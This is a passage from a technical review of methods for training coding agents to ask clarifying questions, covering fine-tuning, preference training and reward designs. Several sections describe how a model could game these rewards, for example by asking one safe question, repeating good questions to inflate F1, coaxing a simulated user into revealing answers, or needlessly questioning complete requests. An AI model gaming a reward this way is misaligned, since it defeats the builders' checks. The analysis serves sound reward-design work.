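2. Gemini then read the original and altered versions together and wrote questions that would recover the difference. It had to phrase them as if it had seen only the altered version.
3. The researchers put an instruction to either ask a question or write code before each altered problem, and used Gemini's questions as the target reply.
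4. They fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on these pairs. In some runs they mixed in original problems paired with working code.

At Wu and Fard's pace of ten minutes per altered exercise, the rewriting alone would have taken about 5,000 hours. But Gemini wrote the questions without comparing programs as ClarifyGPT does, so the procedure doesn't show that a missing detail would change the code. Wu and colleagues argue that Gemini added ambiguity because the altered problems were harder for a language model to predict than the questions. Contest problems would probably be harder to predict than questions even with no details missing, so a comparison with the original problems would have been more informative.

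The researchers tested the model on a revised version of HumanEvalComm, in which they had reworded exercises that didn't clearly call for a question. In the table, the first trained version learned to predict the text of both the problem and the question, while the second learned to predict only the question.

| | Before training | Trained on problem and question | Trained on question only |
|---|---|---|---|
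| Asked a question | 24.1% | 57.4% | 63.6% |
| Asked a good question | 21.3% | 47.7% | 51.9% |
| Solved the exercise after any questions | 42.0% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| Solved complete HumanEval exercises | 73.6% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

GPT-4o mini judged the questions, and its rates differed from those of two human raters by less than 12% on 100 responses. After training, the model asked questions more than twice as often, but the share of good questions fell from about 88% to 82 or 83%.

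The third row is more worrying, because the trained model solved fewer of the altered exercises even though it got answers to more questions. The fall depends on the kind of defect. These figures are for the version trained on questions only:

| Defect | Asked, before and after training | Solved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15.2%, then 62.8% | 48.1%, then 23.7% |
| Contradictory | 1.8%, then 48.8% | 67.1%, then 35.9% |
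| Incomplete | 51.2%, then 76.2% | 32.3%, then 32.4% |

Before this training, DeepSeek Coder solved two thirds of the contradictory exercises while asking almost no questions, so many of the new questions replaced code that would have been correct. The training pairs also end with the question, so the model never practised turning an answer into a program, which may explain why the answers helped so little. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that training preserved coding ability holds only for the complete exercises.

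They don't report how often the model asks about complete exercises. Since it solved 73 to 75% of them, it can't have asked about more than about 27%. But if the prompt for those exercises simply told the model to write code, this result doesn't show whether the model asks needless questions.

Prompting led to fewer questions than fine-tuning, whether Wu and colleagues put up to five examples in the prompt or told the model to reason step by step. With three or more examples, DeepSeek Coder began to ask fewer questions.

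### A separate classifier

Darji and Lutellier use one small model to decide whether to ask questions and another to write them. The first, a classifier based on the compact language model DistilBERT, rates the clarity of a prompt on a four-point scale. They trained it on 4,161 examples written by GPT-4o mini. If it rates a prompt as unclear, a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on 9,969 synthetic pairs, writes the questions. The classifier then rates the prompt again with the user's answers included, and the cycle repeats until the classifier rates the prompt as clear or the cycle reaches a limit. An ordinary Gemma model then writes the code.

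The classifier was 73% accurate in cross-validation on its synthetic data. That accuracy would be a problem if most requests were complete. For example, if 13% of requests were incomplete and the classifier labeled 73% of both complete and incomplete requests correctly, only about 29% of the requests it flagged as incomplete would need a question.

On the graphics processor that Darji and Lutellier used, the second model took an average of 133 seconds to write its questions. A user with a clear prompt could therefore wait more than two minutes for an unnecessary question. Darji and Lutellier describe such questions as a minor burden and don't measure how often they occur.

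Undergraduate research assistants compared the trained model's questions with those of untrained Gemma for 100 vague prompts. They preferred the trained model's questions in 68% of cases for precision and focus, in 53% for how easily the prompt could be rewritten using the question, and in 45% for fit with the programming task, where they rated another 42% as equal. The paper describes these effects as small to medium in one passage and large in another, but its reported values support small to medium.

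In a second study, ten assistants compared final answers in 50 pairs of conversations. They judged the two-model system's answer more correct in 66% of pairs and never less correct. However, the competing model had only the vague prompt, while the two-model system also had a simulated user's answer. The study therefore shows that extra information helps, which could be just as true if an untrained model had asked the questions.

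Before using GPT-4o mini as a source of examples, Darji and Lutellier collected vague requests, questions and answers from the issue threads of the top 1,000 GitHub projects. These real conversations were so noisy that training on them made the model worse.

### Preferring the right action

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model what to do, but not what to avoid. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which adds a rejected reply to each example. One reply asks a clarifying question and the other answers the same conversation directly, and training favours whichever action is right.

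The first column below shows a training pair for a coding request in which the user wants information from a database. The second column shows the same rule applied to a complete request.

| | Incomplete request | Complete request |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Show me information about airports related to the Robinson R-22 aircraft" | "How many singers do we have?" |
| Preferred reply | A question about which information the user wants | `SELECT count(*) FROM singer` |
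| Rejected reply | A query that calculates an average | A clarifying question |

The user in the first example turns out to want an average number of passengers, so the rejected query may have been correct only by luck. ACT rejects it anyway, whereas a reward based on the final result would give a correct query full credit.

The training objective comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of learning from such pairs. For a conversation $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimises

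$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model being trained gives to a reply, and $\pi_0$ is the probability the starting model gave it. The objective falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Gemini writes the initial rejected replies, but ACT keeps updating the pairs with the model's own attempts. If the model takes the wrong action, its attempt becomes the rejected reply. If it takes the right one, a simulated user answers any questions until the model gives its final answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred reply if that answer is correct and the rejected reply if it is wrong. ACT therefore evaluates a question by the final answer it leads to, which annotators rarely do when they judge a single reply.

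Only one of the paper's three tests involves code. For AmbigSQL, Gemini made vague versions of requests from Spider, a collection of questions that a program has to turn into database queries. Half the test requests are complete. The table compares ACT with fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone, using Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training conversations | Right action, fine-tuning | Right action, ACT | Correct query, fine-tuning | Correct query, ACT |
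|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.4% | 80.8% | 21.9% | 43.6% |
| 100 | 97.2% | 99.2% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| 250 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| 14,000 | 99.8% | not tested | 63.1% | not tested |

ACT helped a great deal with 50 training conversations but hardly at all with 250. Even the gain with 50 may have had little to do with the simulated conversations. A simpler form of preference training, which favours a stronger model's replies over a weaker model's, reached 41 to 43% with the same 50. Learning when to ask also didn't make Zephyr good at writing queries. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ten examples in its prompt, took the right action only 72.1% of the time but got 63.5% of the queries right.

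After training on 250 conversations, the ACT model made so few errors that it could have asked questions about at most roughly 0.2% of the complete requests. This is the closest any result in these three papers comes to a measured rate of needless questions. But the incomplete requests include "Tell me about the singers" and "How many are there?", which are easy to distinguish from Spider's precisely worded requests. A model could learn that difference in style from a few hundred examples without learning to find a missing requirement in a long bug report.

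The other two tests are questions about financial reports and about reading passages. With 50 training conversations, ACT scored 82.2 on the financial questions for choosing the right action (an F1 averaged over asking and answering), compared with 69.0 for fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues chose the preferred and rejected actions at random, ACT's score fell to 63.2. This evidence that contrasting the actions matters comes from questions about financial tables, and they didn't repeat the experiment with code.

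On the reading passages, ACT scored 53.3 with 250 conversations and fine-tuning scored 53.5. Human annotators had agreed poorly (0.26) about which of these questions were ambiguous. Chen and colleagues warn that noisy labels can teach a model to ask unnecessary questions. Agreement on SWE-bench issue texts was similarly low, so real GitHub issues might resemble the reading passages more than they resemble AmbigSQL.

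### How many complete requests to include

The most important choice in preparing the examples is the share of incomplete requests, because the model learns from it how readily to ask. Call that share $r$, and suppose that some feature of the wording is $L$ times as common in incomplete requests as in complete ones. A model that fitted the training set perfectly would ask about a request with that feature with probability

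$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{rL}{rL + 1 - r}$$

| Incomplete share of the training set | Wording suggests a complete request ($L = 1/4$) | Wording gives no clue ($L = 1$) | Wording suggests a gap ($L = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the training set included every APPS problem once and all of ClarifyCoder's altered versions, 75% of the examples would be altered problems. If it contained no complete requests, nothing in it would teach the model to do anything except ask.

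The share in training doesn't have to match the share in use, $s$, because a missed question may do more harm than a needless one. If the model always takes the action it considers more likely to be right, training with a share $r$ suits users for whom a missed question is

$$\frac{r/(1-r)}{s/(1-s)}$$

times as bad as a needless one. With 13% of real requests incomplete, this comes to 1.7 for a training share of 20%, 6.7 for an even split and 20 for a share of 75%. An even split is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent that edits a payment system, but probably too high for one that writes short scripts its user will check at once.

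If too few of the training queries are ambiguous, the model can end up asking no questions. This may have happened to Li, Wu and Meng's model after fine-tuning, since few of their queries were ambiguous.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of altered problems in the training data. Their model asked questions on 43.4% of the incomplete exercises when 20% of the problems (2,191) were altered, and on 57.4% when all were. The paper gives the rate before training as 36.9% in this comparison but 24.1% in its main table. If the table is right, the 20% mixture produced more than half of the total increase. The model trained only on questions still asked far less often than the formula predicts, presumably because training did not fully remove its earlier tendency to write code.

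They call 100% the best setting, but their measure can't show which mixture is best because it covers only incomplete exercises. A model that asked about everything would get a perfect question rate. A developer should train on several mixtures and measure missed and needless questions for each, using requests that resemble the ones the agent will receive.

The choice of complete examples matters too. AmbigSQL pairs each vague request with a complete one for the same database and query, so a model can't use the subject to tell which requests are vague. A coding agent would also need examples in which the request is incomplete but the repository contains the answer, so the right action is to search. None of these three training sets includes such examples.

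### What the model copies

Because fine-tuning weights every example equally, the model can learn the form of a good question without learning what makes it useful.

A model trained this way can ask for something the user has already stated. In ClarifyCoder's showcase example, the description says that a function "returns True if there are two distinct elements in the list that" and then breaks off. The model noticed that the description was incomplete, but asked what the function should return if there are two distinct elements, even though the description says True. The missing part is the condition the elements have to meet.

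Models also learn to ask stock questions that suit almost any request. AmbigSQL may encourage this, because the user in its example conversations answers the question with the complete original request. A stock question such as "What would you like to know?" therefore gets as full an answer as a question about the one missing detail.

Filtering the training pairs could remove some of these faults. Fang and colleagues check whether a question is relevant, still unanswered and likely to change the program's behaviour, but they run these checks while the model is working on a request. A developer could run the same checks once on the training set and discard the questions that fail.

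Vijayvargiya and colleagues fine-tuned a model, CLARITI, to ask about GitHub issues and found both faults, redundant questions and generic templates. At that stage, CLARITI's questions raised a coding agent's success rate only from 22.4% to 24.2%, a gain of four or five issues out of 250.

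## Reward functions for asking useful questions

Reinforcement learning raised a coding agent's solve rate on reduced GitHub issues from 24.2% to 36.8% when the agent used CLARITI's questions. The reward scored the questions directly and did not depend on whether the agent's code passed its tests.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues left test results out of the reward mainly because using them would have taken too much computation. CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads an issue and writes all its questions at once. A simulated user answers them, and a separate agent then writes the code. To reward CLARITI for passed tests, the researchers would have had to run that agent for up to 30 steps for every set of questions CLARITI tried, and a failure wouldn't have shown which question was at fault. They instead rewarded questions about the kinds of information that agents need most and that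 users can supply.

### What each kind of information is worth

To find out which kinds of information matter most, they ran the coding agent on 700 reduced issues with nobody to ask. They recorded which of their six kinds each issue still contained and trained three statistical models to predict success from that record. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind contributed to the predictions.

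A fact's Shapley value is the average amount it changes the prediction across every order in which the facts could arrive. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of success when an issue contains neither the error nor the expected behaviour, 30% with only the error, 20% with only the expected behaviour and 34% with both. The error adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 17. The expected behaviour adds 10 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 7.

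The paper gives two sets of weights based on these values. The last two columns show how often GPT-5 and CLARITI asked for each kind of information.

| Information | Weights that add up to 1 | Weights with the largest set to 1 | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 1.00 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 0.60 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
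| Version or environment | 0.163 | 0.59 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Reproduction steps | 0.143 | 0.42 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 0.58 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 0.23 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The published scores appear to use the second set of weights. CLARITI's questions have a reported average weight of 0.622, close to the 0.625 that the second set gives for its mix of questions. The first set can't produce that average because none of its weights exceeds 0.340. The two sets also differ in their relative weights. Dividing the first set by 0.340 would give expected behaviour a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.58 in the second. If Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained with the second set, they rewarded questions about expected behaviour almost as much as questions about implementation, although they describe expected behaviour as much less important.

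The weights are uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers call the ranking a trend rather than a significant result. The models that produced the weights predicted success with just over 80% accuracy. The paper compares this with a baseline of 52%, but always predicting failure would have been 76.3% accurate, because the agent failed on that share of the reduced issues.

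The researchers also averaged the absolute sizes of the Shapley values. A kind of information that made success less likely would therefore earn a positive weight too. And in the simplest of their three models, the average absolute value is roughly

$$2h(1-h)\,|\beta|$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of the information and $h$ is the share of issues that lack it. For the same effect, information missing from half the issues gets 0.5$|\beta|$ and information missing from a tenth gets 0.18$|\beta|$. Part of each weight therefore reflects how often the researchers happened to hide that kind of information. A builder who copies this method should hide each kind equally often.

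### Scoring a set of questions

For a set of $N$ questions, CLARITI's reward averages four scores:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right)$$

$$r_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{\text{redundant}}{N}, \quad r_{\text{varied}} = 1 - \frac{\text{similar}}{N}, \quad r_{\text{answerable}} = \frac{\text{answerable}}{N}, \quad r_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

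A question is redundant if the reduced issue already contains the answer. It is similar if it resembles another question in the set or one that CLARITI recently asked about a different issue. It is answerable if the full issue contains the answer. The weight $w_i$ depends on the kind of information the question requests. During training, the open-weight model Qwen3 32B made all these judgments.

If a set of questions scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures, it earns nothing for the later ones, though one passage in the paper implies that it loses the whole reward. The order matters because a redundant question can always be answered from the full issue. Without the first check, CLARITI could score well by asking for information that users had already given.

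In an invented example, a reduced bug report states that exporting orders has crashed since version 2.3. The full report also contains the error message and a small file that triggers the crash.

| Question | Redundant | Similar | Answerable | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the exact error message? | No | No | Yes | 1.00 |
| Which version are you using? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.59 |
| Could you share a small order file that causes the crash? | No | No | Yes | 0.42 |
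| Which function in the exporter fails? | No | No | No | 0.60 |

The first three scores are each 0.75. The relevance score is 2.61/4, or 0.65, and the reward is about 0.73.

Dropping the question about the version would raise the reward to about 0.84, as it should. But asking only for the error message would give a perfect 1.0, and also asking for the order file would lower the reward to 0.93, even though the file would probably help. All four scores are averages over the questions asked, so the reward doesn't measure how many of the missing details those questions cover. A model could exploit this by asking only one safe question.

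CLARITI didn't do so in its 200 training steps, possibly because the training also limited how far it could move from its starting point. It went from asking 1.5 questions per issue after fine-tuning to asking 3.0. It could still happen with longer training.

The formulas also don't define a reward for asking nothing, because they would divide by zero. That reward matters because it determines when asking nothing is the better choice. On one matplotlib issue, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count this in CLARITI's favour, but they trained and tested it on reduced issues, so their results don't show how often it would ask nothing about a complete one.

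### What the reward achieved

The table shows results for 250 reduced issues. The number of answerable questions is the average number asked multiplied by the share judged answerable.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Gap closed | Questions per issue | Answerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 38% | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 69% | 5.1 | 1.9 |
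| CLARITI | 36.8% | 75% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| CLARITI, fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 9% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| CLARITI, no answerability score | 24.4% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| CLARITI, no relevance score | 32.0% | 50% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| None, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 88% is CLARITI's score as a share of full performance (36.8 divided by 41.6). Without any questions, that share would be 54%, so CLARITI closes 75% of the gap between asking no questions and full performance.

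CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three issues, 92 to 89, and could easily reverse in another run. Matching GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions is more impressive, given CLARITI's size. However, the researchers asked GPT-5 only for "a limited number" of questions, and it might have done just as well if they had told it to pick its best three.

The number of questions also isn't a good measure of the user's effort. For a bug in which Sphinx, a documentation tool, added unwanted spaces to PDF files, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduces the problem and the software versions. A user can provide these, but preparing the example may take longer than answering several short questions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or added by the typesetting program, which most users wouldn't know.

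Removing the answerability score caused the largest drop, with 31 fewer issues solved. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its context, but their own figures make that doubtful. For each issue, GPT-5 asked roughly 3.2 questions that didn't count as answerable, twice as many as the version of CLARITI trained without the answerability score, and its agent still solved 35.6% of the issues. The version trained without the answerability score and the one trained without the relevance score got about the same number of useful answers, yet their results differ by 19 issues. This difference may come from the particular details they asked about or from chance variation between training runs. The paper has no matching tests for the first two scores.

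### Rewarding questions about a known gap

If the training data include a list of what is missing from each request, the reward can check questions against that list. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, did this for questions in mathematics, medicine and general reasoning. They had a language model remove details from complete questions and list what it had removed. Their method, AskBench, gives fixed scores for each turn. If $m$ details are missing and the model's latest question asks about $c$ of them, the score is

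$$r_t = \begin{cases} -2.0 & \text{if the model answers early} \\ -0.8 & \text{if it asks and } c = 0 \\ 0.8 & \text{if } 0 < c < m \\ 1.0 & \text{if } c = m \end{cases}$$

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong answer −1.0 and another question −2.0.

These scores discourage guessing much more strongly than an outcome reward does, because an early answer loses 2.0 even if it is right. They also discourage vague questions such as "Can you tell me more?", which match nothing on the list.

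A model could exploit these reward functions by asking for many details in one question. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the complete question describes an older man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain, while the reduced version mentions only a patient with chest pain. A model that always asked for age, medical history, onset and test results would earn 1.0 without adapting its question to the case. A coding agent could do the same by sending every user a full bug-report form. As written, the formula also scores only the latest question, so a model could earn another 0.8 by repeating itself.

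The formula doesn't work for complete requests. When nothing is missing, $c$ and $m$ are both 0, so the same question meets the conditions for both −0.8 and 1.0. Any early answer also receives a penalty of 2.0, so training on complete requests without changing the formula would teach the model to ask every user questions.

In *HiL-Bench*, Trinh and colleagues applied the idea of a known list to coding. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on F1, the combination of precision and recall that the benchmark also uses to score questions. They report that the model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and that the gains carried over between software and database work. This is evidence that a model trained with such a reward can learn more than habits specific to one kind of task.

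F1 penalizes irrelevant questions, but an agent can raise its score by repeating relevant ones. Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks four questions, two of which each address a different gap. Precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. If the agent then asks each of its good questions three more times, 8 of its 10 questions are relevant. Precision rises to 80% and F1 to 62%, although the agent has learned nothing new. Counting only the first question about each gap as relevant would prevent this.

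### Rewarding answers that make the right result likelier

A list of missing details isn't necessary if the reward can measure what an answer changes. This is the idea behind CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues used to train a model to ask about financial tables. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the known correct answer $y^*$ is, with and without the user's reply $u$:

$$IG = \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with } u) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without } u)$$

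If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiply it by 0.3, so the reward for this question is about 0.33. A question that elicits nothing useful receives a reward of about 0, even if it sounds sensible.

A second term rewards the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for answering a clear query directly, apart from the reward for the answer itself. The table shows what each term contributed:

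| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter model | Answer score (F1) | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.3% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Plus the gain from each reply | 73.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus the bonus for the decision to ask | 74.4% | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Plus both | 79.5% | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus did the most to make the model ask questions, and the gain made those questions more useful. But the model also asked more needless questions. Because only 16% of these queries are ambiguous, about 61% of the fully trained model's clarifying questions were about clear ones. The starting model may be partly responsible. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 9B, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. All of these results come from single training runs.

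Without the bonus, the model asked less often, and the share of its questions that failed roughly doubled. Sometimes it wrote a question and then supplied the user's answer itself, and sometimes it restated the query without asking anything. A builder should check that each question stops the agent and gets a real reply before rewarding it.

Freezing the model that estimates the likelihoods also keeps the scoring standard from changing with every update. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions, the trained model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, and its answer score fell to 60.7%.

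An inaccurate simulated user can still distort the reward by making a good question look useless or harmful. Li and colleagues examined eight replies from a 3-billion-parameter simulator and found that only one matched what the user meant. For example, when asked which expense the user wanted, the simulator named the wrong one. The model trained with this simulator asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. With a 7-billion-parameter simulator, all eight replies were right and the results were close to those with GPT-4o.

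The easiest way to exploit this reward is to get the simulated user to reveal the answer, so Li and colleagues forbade the simulated user to mention numbers from the tables.

The CIGAsk paper doesn't test the method on code, where it would face a further difficulty. A financial question usually has one short answer, but many programs can fix the same bug. If $y^*$ were the developers' fix, a reply that revealed a variable name would make that exact text more likely without making the agent's code any more correct. Measuring the likelihood of tests' expected outputs might work better.

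### Rewarding questions only when the result is right

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, give no credit for a question unless the final answer is correct. With the basic reward for a correct answer set to 1, their formula is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if it is right and the model asked nothing} \\ 1 + \dfrac{5-n}{4}\,H & \text{if it is right after } n \text{ questions} \end{cases}$$

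A language model rates how helpful the questions were, giving a score $H$ between 0 and 1. When $H$ is 0.8, a right answer earns the model being trained 1.8 after one question, 1.6 after two and 1.0 after five, the most it can ask. This stops the model from collecting rewards for pleasant questions that don't lead to a right answer.

This method was tested on code. DeepSeek-R1 first reasoned through a set of problems, and another model inserted clarifying questions and simulated replies where DeepSeek-R1 was least certain. After fine-tuning on these examples, a 7-billion-parameter model passed 9.1% of BigCodeBench-Chat, a set of interactive coding tasks. Reinforcement learning with the reward and a simulated user raised its pass rate to 22.9%. The closest competitor passed 19.7%, but it was a model specialised in mathematics and prompted to ask questions, so beating it is less impressive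 than it sounds.

The formula has a serious flaw. It rewards questions even when the request is complete, although Chen and colleagues write that it rewards direct answers when a query is clear. Suppose the model solves a complete request 90% of the time whether or not it asks a question. Answering directly gets an average reward of 0.9, while first asking one question with a helpfulness score of 0.5 gets 1.35. Even if the judge gave every needless question a 0, asking would score no lower than answering directly.

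The results fit this prediction. On a set of reading questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous ones and 29.5% of the clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o. The simplest fix is to penalize every question and give the bonus only when the request is known to be incomplete.

Sun and colleagues use penalties instead. For their agent, which identifies the functions that need changing to resolve a GitHub issue, the reward is

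$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preferences}}$$

The effort term adds 0.05 if the user can answer every question from the full issue. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as reading the code. The preference term adds 0.05 for following the user's wishes and applies penalties for violating them.

These penalties train the agent to ask questions that a user can answer easily. With the full reward, 75.6% of sessions were easy for the user, compared with only 37.8% without the effort term. Removing the preference term instead raised the share of easy sessions to 87.2%, but the share in which the agent followed the user's preferences fell from 89.3% to 47.3%. The two goals partly conflict, so a builder has to decide how much extra user effort to accept in order to follow preferences more often.

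This scheme doesn't penalize easy questions, so the agent could ask for every detail in the full issue, needed or not, unless a user's preferences discourage it. Sun and colleagues also limit the total reward to between 0 and 1 before each update. Penalties for bad questions therefore can't lower the reward below 0 when the agent fails the task completely, and bonuses can't raise it above 1 when the agent succeeds completely.

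The methods differ most in how they score lucky guesses and attempts that fail despite good questions. This table compares four attempts at a request with one missing detail. Its figures use a helpfulness of 0.8 for Chen and colleagues, a likelihood that rises from 20% to 60% for CIGAsk, and no preference term for Sun and colleagues.

| Attempt | AskBench | CIGAsk | Chen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
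|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses and is right | −2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Guesses and is wrong | −2.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a good question and is right | 1.0, then 1.0 | 0.33, then 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Asks a good question and is wrong | 1.0, then −1.0 | 0.33, then 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 |

Sun and colleagues reward a lucky guess as much as a question that leads to the right result, so the agent learns to ask only to the extent that answers raise its success rate. Chen and colleagues give no credit for a good question if the agent then makes a coding mistake. That could be a problem for large repository tasks, where even an agent with complete information fails most of the time. AskBench and CIGAsk credit the question separately, but neither has been tested on such tasks.

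### Choosing and testing a reward

For a coding agent, passed tests should remain the main part of the reward if the builder can afford to run them with a simulated user, because scores for individual questions can easily end up rewarding questions that don't help. If full runs cost too much, rewarding the agent for identifying the functions to change is a reasonable substitute, since it still measures progress on the task.

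The next step is to set a question cost. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score a whole conversation as

$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the assistant identifies what the user meant and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the cost of the conversation and $P$ is the total penalty for useless or repeated questions. They use this to evaluate question answering and product search, and haven't tested it on code. Their cost depends on how much the assistant writes, so a question like "Logs?" is nearly free even if finding the logs takes the user ten minutes. The user's time, compared with the time a wrong result would waste, is a better basis for a coding agent.

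In CLARITI's results, whether asking is worthwhile depends on the penalty per question. A penalty of 0.02 would fit a two-minute question that could prevent a 100-minute mistake. At that penalty, the average score per issue would be 0.31 for CLARITI, 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for GPT-5 nano, compared with 0.22 for asking nothing, so GPT-5 nano's questions would do more harm than good. CLARITI's questions would stop being worthwhile at a penalty of 0.048.

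Those figures assume that every request is incomplete. If only 13% were, and CLARITI also asked three questions about each complete request, a penalty of 0.006 would cancel the benefit of its questions. The training set therefore needs complete requests as controls, matched to the incomplete ones in length and style, with a reward for not asking about them. Sun and colleagues report that their agent learned to ask only when necessary, although just one in 13 of their training prompts was complete. But they shortened issues so much that the agent could have learned to react to length.

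Before training, the builder should calculate the reward for some undesirable behaviours by hand, as in the examples above. This quick check should cover asking one safe question and stopping, sending a long questionnaire, repeating a good question, and questioning a complete request. If any of these earns more than the desired behaviour, the reward function needs fixing.

During training, a model other than the reward judge should also score a sample of the agent's questions. If the reward keeps rising while the second judge's scores stay flat, the agent is probably exploiting the first judge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI with Qwen3 32B as judge and evaluated it with GPT-5. Using a separate judge was sensible, but GPT-5 had also rewritten the test issues and simulated the user, so any quirk in how it identified missing details could have affected the whole evaluation. People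 should also check some of the judgments, and hidden tests should determine whether the questions improved the code.

The last step is a trial with real users. Chen and colleagues collected about 500 comparisons from eight people, who preferred the trained model in 52.5% of them and the original in 19.6%. But the participants belonged to the research group and were solving school mathematics problems with a missing fact. Sun and colleagues report that their training also improved real users' satisfaction on coding tasks.

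A more demanding trial would use developers' own requests and randomly assign each one to either the agent from before training or the one from after. The builder would record which questions the developers answered, how long they took to answer and whether they kept the code. If developers often skip questions that the simulated user always answered, the simulated user should refuse to answer those questions in the next round of training.
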